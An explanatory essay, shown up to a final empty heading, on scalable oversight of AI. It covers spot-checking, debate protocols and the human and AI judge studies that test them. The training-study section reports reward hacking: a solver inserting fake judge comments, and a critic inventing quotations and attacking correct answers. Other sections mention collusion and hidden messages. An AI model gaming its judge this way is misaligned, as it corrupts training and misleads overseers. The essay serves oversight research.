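With seven answers per claim, there is a good chance that every verdict is right. But this takes 7,168 answers, and the official turned to spot-checks because she couldn't manage 1,024. Voting could save her time only if copies of the AI cast the votes.

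Copies of one AI share errors, and people do too, to a lesser degree. Rephrasing a question helps only if somebody misread it the first time, and asking five engineers doesn't help if all five consult the same outdated map. If everyone is wrong about the same 1% of roughly 1,000 claims, about ten false claims will remain no matter how many votes are taken.

It may be better to put the redundancy into the plan itself. A grid with spare transformers and more than one route to each district can tolerate some false claims about its parts. If the design survives any one false claim but fails with two, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence falls only from 973 to 795. It falls to 29 if the plan can fail only when about a tenth of its claims are false, but few engineers would promise that much tolerance for a whole city's grid.

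The official also has to treat a false claim differently when the plan is robust. Suppose the plan can tolerate errors in a tenth of its claims and only 1% are false. The plan is fine, but 29 random checks will still find at least one false claim about a quarter of the time. If she rejected every plan in which she found an error, she would reject many good ones. She could instead check 61 claims and accept the plan if no more than two are false. That rule accepts a plan with 1% false claims about 98% of the time and rejects one with 10% false claims about 95% of the time.

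### A forecast and a chain of requirements

Suppose the AI also forecasts that the city will need more electricity in ten years, because it counts 717 of 1,024 studies as pointing that way. If there is actually no majority in favour, the AI must have misread at least 205 studies, a fifth of the total. Fourteen random checks would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those misreadings. An official could do many of these checks in an afternoon, and they would give her useful evidence about the forecast.

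This works only when the margin is wide. If the AI counted 520 studies in favour, eight misreadings would be enough to remove the majority, and she would need 319 checks.

A wide margin can also be misleading. If all the studies rely on the same population projection, the forecast can be wrong even if the AI read every study correctly. Checking its readings would never reveal this, because the weak point is an assumption the studies share. She would have to look up where several of them got their population figures and notice that they used the same source.

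Goldwasser and Kalai point out another limit, that a robust final output does not make the intermediate results robust. The forecast for the whole city may rest on hundreds of studies, of which only three cover the eastern districts. If the official uses the eastern figure to decide where to build a substation, her fourteen checks of the full set give her almost no evidence that the figure is right.

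The argument that a hospital will have power is different because every claim in it must be true. The transformer must be large enough, the cable must be able to carry the load, the circuit breakers must work together, and the crews must connect everything in the right order. If any one of these claims is false, the hospital has no power, even if all the others are true. If she checks thirty of these claims and finds them sound, she still knows little about the thirty-first.

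Most large plans contain both kinds of argument, so the official can split her checks between them. Suppose 60 of the 1,024 claims belong to chains like the hospital's, and the other 964 feed into estimates that would still hold if a tenth of those claims were wrong. She can check all 60 and a random 29 of the rest, for a total of 89. She also has to judge how the hospital claims fit together, because a missing connection can cut the supply just as a false claim can.

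The official probably lacks the engineering knowledge to draw up the list of 60 herself. If she asks the AI, it will answer honestly, but she will be relying on its view of which failures matter. Suppose it mistakenly believes that one of the hospital's circuit breakers has a backup, and so leaves it off the list. The false claim about that breaker is then among the other 964, where her 29 checks have a 3% chance of including it.

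## Can a second AI lead the approver to the flaw?

A second AI could prevent the official's mistake about the circuit breaker by telling her that the breaker has no backup. It would have to know this and have a reason to mention it.

Debate gives a second AI a reason to point out the flaw, since a debater wins by exposing the other's errors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State. He put in a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislature passed the laws without the sponsors noticing them. To trust a law drafted by an AI, knowledgeable lawyers would have to check the whole text. An equally skilled lawyer working against Moses could have shown the legislators which phrases to read.

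Debate does not supply the missing knowledge. Its theory mostly assumes two debaters of equal ability, often two copies of one model, so that neither can hide a flaw from the other. But copies share honest mistakes. If both wrongly believe the breaker has a backup, neither will tell the official that it doesn't. She would do better with an opponent that had learned from different sources, although this departs from the theory's usual setup. One of the researchers behind a 2025 debate protocol warned that if the first debater is a stronger or very different model, it may make arguments that its opponent can't defend against. That risk matters less to an official whose AI is honest than to one who suspects hers is lying.

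### Pointing to one step in a complete argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which one AI, Alice, writes out her whole argument and another, Bob, points to one wrong step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes instructions to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine them. People have to judge whether a flaw is "clear", so a person following the instructions would need a great many expert opinions.

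Alice follows the instructions and records every step. Where they call for an expert's opinion, she predicts what the expert would say. Bob reads the record and names a step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which requires at most one expert opinion, and Alice wins if the step is right. If Alice is honest, there is no wrong step for Bob to name. If she has made a wrong step, Bob can find it by repeating her work.

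The judge therefore makes only one judgement, however long the record is. The honest debater does little more work than the task requires, even if a dishonest opponent computes for far longer. In the grid plan, Alice would predict all 2,047 of the official's judgements, Bob would review them, and the official would make only one herself.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every logical step in a computation. Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge reads Bob's message and three of Alice's entries. That comes to 13 bits, or yes-or-no symbols, for the grid plan's 1,023 branching points, and 33 bits for a tree with a billion leaves. These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which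 step to name.

Human judgements also vary between people. In a version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for this, Alice gives a probability for each judgement, such as 80% of experts calling a study sound. The debaters generate random numbers together to decide which answer the record continues with, so neither controls the outcome. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge asks for the judgement many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

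This version works only if small errors in the probabilities change the final result little. Suppose the right figure for each of the grid plan's 1,024 claims is 99.9%, and Alice writes 100%. Each figure is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but she has presented the plan as certain to be sound when the chance is 36%. The judge would struggle to prove any single figure wrong. Measuring a probability near 50% to within five points takes about 400 opinions, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 40,000.

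Somebody also has to write the whole argument down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to a programmer who must document every piece of a program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism. For longer arguments, the debaters would have to expand only the part in dispute. If an AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps and a person needs 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one, Alice could write the first 1,000, let Bob pick one, and expand only that, for a total of 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if she fills her first list with claims that neither debater can check, the argument is obfuscated again, because Bob doesn't know which claim to pick.

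### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show that his numbers are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

- Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random, using Bob's probability, and pays Alice a small reward if it matches her answer.
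- Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
- Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
- The protocol draws truth values for the sub-claims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim above. Alice gains if Bob's earlier figure was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
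- Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the process with it. At the bottom of the tree, the human judge's answer takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose the grid plan is sound and Alice says so, but Bob gives it only a 10% chance of being sound. Alice says this is too low and splits the plan in two. If Bob gives both halves high probabilities, they imply a probability for the whole plan well above his 10%, and Alice collects her reward. To stay consistent, he must put at least one of the halves at 55% or less. Alice picks that half and again says his figure is too low. Eventually, Bob either contradicts himself or reaches a leaf that the official can see is true. The rewards grow each round so that Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

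Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 leaves is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the plan no chance of being sound and each half a 50% chance of containing the error. Each time Alice chooses a half, he divides his doubt equally between its two parts. After ten splits, he gives her leaf a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If Alice says that is too low, she will almost always be right and gain 1/1,024 of a point, but once in 1,024 debates she will land on the false leaf and lose nearly a whole point, so on average she gains nothing. Bob therefore wins by reporting his uncertainty honestly, even though he doesn't know where the error is.

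*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares the approver's role to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a large change to a program, but can tell from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

The paper proves that if Alice lies, some Bob can limit her average winnings without using too much more computation than she does. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, then adjusts his probabilities whenever Alice can tell them from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited. Nobody can run this procedure because it needs the true answers, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will produce him.

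His size also grows very fast with the number of sub-claims in a split, because he must give a probability for every combination. The bound in the proof includes the factor 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a small chance p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × p chance of changing, however the errors are related. Suppose a conclusion needs all 50 of its sub-claims, and exactly one, chosen at random, is wrong. Each sub-claim has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 50. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

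### Objections to the 2025 protocol

When the researchers announced the protocol, one commenter admired the mathematics but thought the title claimed too much. They thought the result shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. The corrected version keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

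The disagreement was about what the problem had been. Somebody replied that the protocol stops a dishonest debater from profiting, which should count as significant news. The commenter answered that the problem in the 2020 write-up was how to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that looks the same. A judge could always have avoided deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The commenter did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. This seems right for the formal example with one false leaf among 1,024. If all the leaves were true and Bob gave the same probabilities, an honest Alice would earn about a thousandth of a point per debate, while a dishonest one would average zero. Detecting the difference would take so many debates that reading all the leaves would be quicker.

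A second objection was that the definition of stability excludes every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The reply was to agree that stability is only one requirement. The argument also has to be compact, and Alice has to know the answers to her own sub-claims. One example of an unstable question is whether the largest human is male. If men and women were nearly equal in size on average, a tiny change in the estimated difference could reverse the answer.

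Another commenter asked what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias, such as doubting any claim with negative wording. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, so she could phrase them to make the judge contradict himself. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. The reply was that this was indeed a big issue. Debate is a faster way to get the verdict people would reach by going through the whole tree, so if their bias would make that verdict wrong, debate gets it wrong too. The outdated flood map poses this problem for the official if she trusts it as much as the AI does.

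The researchers showed in 2025, before the correction, that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims it ultimately rests on. They left open how often real questions have such evidence, and whether a judge given three pieces of evidence can tell that they are independent.

### Limiting how fragile an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a test of the argument's structure. In its example, an AI has finished a social science research project and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The debaters agree that the assumption is justified if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

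Alice lists the 99 papers and says that two-thirds of them, or 66, support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of picking a false one, slightly more than one in four. He doesn't need to know which claims are false or read any of the papers. Eleven random picks would catch a false claim about 95% of the time.

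Suppose Alice had said instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false answer would remove the majority. Under the protocol's rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her claim depends too much on single papers, so he doesn't have to check all 50.

To apply the same test to any argument, Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight. He makes the overall total as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest total is again ρ, here called fractional block sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is just under 4. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

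The debaters agree in advance on the largest ρ they will allow. If the ρ of Alice's argument exceeds it, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks an answer at random, with heavier answers more likely. Any set of errors that reverses the conclusion weighs at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to support the answer he picked with a new list, and so on until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

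Suppose every claim rests on 99 others, ρ is 4 each time, and the argument is three levels deep. If the top claim is false, each path has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. The chance that 191 paths all miss is at most (63/64)^191, just under 5%. The table gives the same calculation for other depths.

| Levels | Paths for a 95% chance of catching a false claim | Claims at the bottom |
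|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 766 | 96,059,601 |

A person who spent fifteen minutes on each claim would need about 48 hours to check the 191 claims at the bottom, and more than a century of full-time work to check all 970,299. She would also have to confirm that the lists along each path support the claims above them, which the protocol assumes she can do.

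The protocol has other advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions. Bob can follow the same honest strategy whatever Alice does, while in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make the debaters easier to train.

An official with an honest AI gets more from this protocol, because the guarantee covers any false answer, including one that Alice sincerely believes. Bob doesn't need to be a rival or know anything about power grids. He calculates weights and picks at random, which an ordinary computer program could do while the official questions a single AI. This gives the official a way to decide where to look and when to reject an argument as too fragile. Bob can't catch a mistake that the official would also make, because under the theorem,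 a claim at the bottom counts as true if the human judge says it is.

### Why no cleverer protocol avoids the cost

The number of paths grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that this is close to the best possible. Even if the judge and an honest Bob work together, see the whole tree and can ask Alice anything, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgements to be right 95% of the time when every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For the three-level example with ρ at 4, that minimum is 58 judgements, compared with the protocol's 191.

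In the grid plan, every claim needs both of the claims below it, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels. The bound is then 922 judgements for 1,024 leaves, nearly as many as the 973 random checks the official would need on her own, so an honest opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is can hardly help her.

The result treats human judgement as an oracle, so the debaters can learn how a person would answer a question only by asking it, and they can't predict one answer with certainty from another. The proof also assumes that no two leaves contain the same question. As with the laboratory tests that behave like coin tosses, a real plan may be easier to check because its claims are connected.

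The bound also counts every judgement Bob makes by predicting what the official would say, so it matters mainly for trees too large even for an AI to search.

### Sound plans that fail the test

This protection also means that Alice can lose when her conclusion is true. If she can find only fragile arguments for it, Bob can refuse them all. For example, if all sixty claims in the chain must be true for the hospital to stay supplied, ρ is 60, and a debate with a limit of 4 would reject the plan even if every transformer, cable and breaker was right.

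*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this as erring on the side of safety, since its protocol can't distinguish a true conclusion from a false one when both rest on unstable arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* adds that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That advice is reasonable for a survey of published research, but the hospital's supply does depend on each part.

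The 2025 paper raises the hope that important questions come in two kinds. Some depend on every step, as mathematical proofs do, and debaters could write those in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Others depend on a lot of imperfect evidence and would suit debate. The hospital's supply doesn't fit this division well, because every claim in it matters but Lean can't check whether the crews can work in the proposed order.

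Alice only needs to find one stable argument, so the rule gives her a reason to look for a better one or build more redundancy into the plan. If the city can't afford that, the official will have to check all sixty claims or do without the protocol's guarantee.

### What else has to be true

Even a perfect protocol is only part of an argument that an AI is safe to rely on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, 2025) sets out the rest. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. It depends on four claims: the AI has become good at debate, an AI that is good at debate is mostly honest, the AI will stay honest while people use it, and its work can tolerate some errors.

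The protocols in this section bear mainly on the second claim. The fourth claim is a problem for the grid plan, because a method that makes an AI right on almost all questions may still let through the one false claim that cuts off a hospital. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* names other gaps, including consistent errors in human judgement and the possibility that debaters hide information in the wording of their sub-claims.

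Debate also requires both AIs to try to win. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge. Their approach relies on beginning with models that don't collude and training them in a way that gives them no reason to start colluding.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that for some problems, a few wrong rulings by the judge can lead the debaters to make many times that number of mistakes.

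### Training a solver and a critic

The largest published test of debate training comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way to train a model when nobody has the right answers, in which another AI judges the model's work and the model is rewarded for what the judge approves. But the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

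The team used competition mathematics problems so they could measure accuracy against known answers that the training didn't use. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. As Alice, it solved a problem, and as Bob, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest. For comparison, the team also trained the model with the same judge but no Bob, and separately with rewards based on the true answers.

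| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The difference is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues thought what happened after accuracy peaked mattered more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it accepted more of what she wrote. With Bob, these tricks did not take hold and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because in real use nobody would have the true answers needed to know when to stop training.

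The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob's criticism then helped less, but letting Alice answer it raised her accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge.

Bob did not become a reliable guide to errors, though. In early runs without a word limit, he won on almost every problem by writing at great length, whether or not Alice was right. The team had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, which may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. In one version, the team instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from the reward to attack them anyway. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording. With the weaker judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

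Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because after training they keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible, whatever the truth. Bob's job is to make training harder for a careless Alice. This may give the official a better AI, but not an assistant whose criticisms she can trust when she reviews a plan.

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss as the closest to their own, found more exploitation of the judge. They used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. Alice's accuracy rose during training and ended up between what the judge alone achieved and what the true answers achieved. Meanwhile, the judge got worse. In the longer debates, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the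 first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree with a solution at first and then denounce it in strong language in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

With a stronger judge, the same behaviour developed more slowly, and the training methods gave similar accuracy. The published curves came from one random starting point, and the team cautioned against reading too much into them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. They think Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) because it could already solve most of the problems. Neither experiment used a deep tree of claims or tested obfuscated arguments.

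In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate itself, and the system didn't learn. The questions were about passages several thousand words long. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. Bob was trained to bring his probabilities close to those verdicts, while Alice was rewarded for finding claims he had misjudged.

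Bob's accuracy wavered around 60% without improving. Alice's average reward mostly stayed below zero, and measurements showed that training had hardly changed her behaviour. In a sample debate from a larger version, her sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave each one a probability near 50%. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train.

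Guan and Hou call the failure structural, meaning that the rewards that favour honesty in theory gave the models too weak a signal to learn from. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the more ordinary one, that the models were too small to split a question sensibly. They acknowledge that the small models, shallow trees and noisy judges probably contributed. They don't present the result as a refutation of the theory, and their experiment never reached the stage where it could test hidden flaws.

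Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to what the official needs. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to judge accurately whether a solution was correct when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy, for him to learn what would persuade it.

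## How well do judges do when they question a single AI?

The closest evidence on how well an official can question an AI without a second AI's help comes from consultancy experiments. In many of them, the experimenters assign the adviser an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. These experiments therefore measure how well judges catch lies. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer, so its wrong answers are more like honest mistakes.

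### Judges who had not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. An adviser who had read it defended one of the answers and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions after each round and lost a few points for every extra round. The 19 participants, mostly student debaters at New York University, served as both judges and advisers. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers or debaters.

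| Who argued | Judge accuracy with one adviser | Judge accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If exactly half of the advisers had the wrong answer, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% means that they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. With GPT-4, the pattern was reversed. Judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the right answer and 87% when it defended the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, so a judge could catch it lying or get it to argue well for the other answer. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge had no lie to catch and could never be sure that one wouldn't come later.

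An official who knows that her AI is honest has no such doubt. In this experiment, she could have asked the adviser which answer it believed and accepted it. Since the adviser had read the story, she would nearly always have been right. Honesty would also have prevented many of the judges' mistakes. They reached the wrong verdict in about 25 of the 96 sessions with human advisers, and in 13 of those they failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. But in about five, an honest adviser failed to present important evidence, and the official's AI could do the same.

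The judges also had to state how confident they were, under a scoring rule that heavily penalised confident mistakes. With a single human adviser, they scored worse on average than if they had said fifty-fifty at the start and stopped. This was partly because they lost points for extra rounds, but they were also overconfident.

### Stronger advisers, and advisers that choose their answer

Two studies from 2024 varied this design. In one of them, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used language models of different strengths as advisers. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and their accuracy fell because half of the advisers were defending wrong answers.

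In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and his colleagues used weaker language models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. The judge could question the adviser between rounds. The adviser argued either for an assigned answer or, in open consultancy, for an answer it chose. According to Recchia and colleagues, open consultancy was hard to beat reliably. This makes sense if the adviser is usually right, because a judge who simply agrees with it will usually be right too.

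The term "open consultancy" comes from Fabien Roger, who proposed a harder version in which the adviser chooses its own answer and is then trained with rewards to win the judge's approval. An official might face this version without knowing it. An AI trained on people's approval may explain its wrong answers as convincingly as its correct ones, even if it never says anything it believes is false.

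### Claims about COVID-19

Judges in the story experiment had no opinion at the start. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The participants judged the truth of factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o defended an assigned verdict, citing sources, and answered the judge's questions over three rounds.

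Judges' accuracy hardly changed when they questioned a single AI adviser, falling from 61.4% before the conversation to 60.0% afterwards. When two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Judges with one adviser moved towards whichever verdict it defended, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Based on the published counts, their accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser defended the right verdict and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended the wrong one.

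Suppose these rates stayed the same with an adviser that was right 95% of the time. Judges who questioned it would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 95% for people who accepted every answer. The real gap should be smaller, because judges would probably trust such an adviser more if they knew its record. But the calculation shows why judges' accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy of simple deference to measure the value of questioning.

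Talking with one adviser also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with one adviser as with a debate. Researchers measure how closely stated confidence matches outcomes with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after questioning one adviser.

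A more recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also found no benefit from a single adviser. Human judges who heard one adviser went from 51% to 49% accuracy, while those who heard a debate went from 41% to 58%. This comparison is less clear than the COVID-19 study's because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve.

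### When a conversation persuades more than an answer

If judges move towards the adviser's answer, discussing it with the adviser may do more harm than simply being told it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Students answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI and could change their answers. In the first two experiments, the AI was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, making false statements if necessary. The students knew only that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Their conversations averaged about six messages.

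The first four conversations gave the adviser a record of being right or wrong. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. One group of students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and another group never did.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth, if they had learned the answers | Students persuaded in the fifth, if they had not |
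|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Among students who didn't find out the correct answers, those whose adviser had misled them four times in a row trusted it as much as those whose adviser had been right every time. The two groups came from separate experiments, but a third experiment randomly assigned students to the two conditions and found the same pattern.

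In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. It persuaded 42% of students in conversation. When the screen showed only a line stating which answer the AI thought was correct, 17% changed their minds. The conversation therefore misled many students who would have ignored the same answer without an explanation.

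An honest AI wouldn't try to mislead the official, but if it believed something false, it would still explain it as well as it could. The students were poor at telling honest mistakes from deliberate attempts to mislead. Those who knew their adviser had always been wrong thought it about as likely that the adviser had made errors as that somebody had told it to argue for wrong answers.

The students had some sense of the truth on questions they felt sure about. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, it was as persuasive when wrong as when right. The official can expect to judge claims about budgets and contracts, which she understands, better than claims about switchgear.

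She also won't learn the right answers soon, because the city will take four years to rebuild the grid. She can get some feedback earlier by checking a few of the AI's answers with manufacturers or the water department and recording the results.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested a situation closer to the official's, because their AI had no instructions to defend a wrong answer. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked, and they knew it was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the chatbot got exactly three of each person's four questions right.

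The participants' instructions for cross-examining the AI suggested asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, requesting detailed reasoning, and asking about each option in a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

Judges' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation with the AI to 71% afterwards. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so the judges would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

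The AI got 192 of the 768 questions wrong, and participants answered 72 of those correctly. But they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the AI got right. They were right about 82% of the time when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong. These rates are close to the 84% and 37% in the COVID-19 study, even though the AI in that study was defending an assigned verdict and this one was not.

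Not all of the 72 successes came from good questions. In 20 cases, the AI gave the right answer in conversation after getting it wrong when the researchers asked directly, and a few other successes were accidents. In 40 cases, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Cross-examination therefore worked on about one in five of the AI's mistakes. That is much better than nothing for a layperson with seven minutes, but cross-examination also led people to reject many correct answers.

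Half of the participants first read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. This made them less inclined to follow the AI, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could have been chance. Their stated probabilities were less accurate. An official could copy this method by asking her AI for the best case against its plan. An honest AI can write one if it says that it doesn't believe the conclusion.

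The study also casts doubt on an earlier, more hopeful result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examination helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data on factual questions and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models improve, because it depends on people knowing answers that the model gets wrong. Participants may also have talked longest about the hardest questions, in which case the extra exchanges didn't cause the mistakes.

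In a second study, participants researched an AI's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Checking only where the explanation points

Other human studies also link explanations to false agreement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's answers, while links to sources can help them reject wrong ones. Both explanations and links can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a problem if those questions are the safeguard.

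People may do better if they form their own view first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5 points on questions it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could have been due to chance. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a question themselves without seeing the AI's answers. The official could write down her own judgement of a claim before asking the AI about it.

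Experiments with AI judges show in more detail how an explanation can mislead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved problems and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The solver chose its own answer, so this was open consultancy. The judge couldn't ask questions, because a small trial had found no significant gain in accuracy from allowing them.

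In one puzzle, the solver claimed that the output grid consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge confirmed that the solver's grid matched this pattern and accepted the answer, although 165 cells were wrong. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the pattern, but the judge never tested the pattern against that example.

An official would make the same mistake if she checked the AI's claim about the substation site only against the flood map it cites. She needs evidence that the AI's explanation doesn't use, such as photographs of the site after the storm.

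### One independent critique

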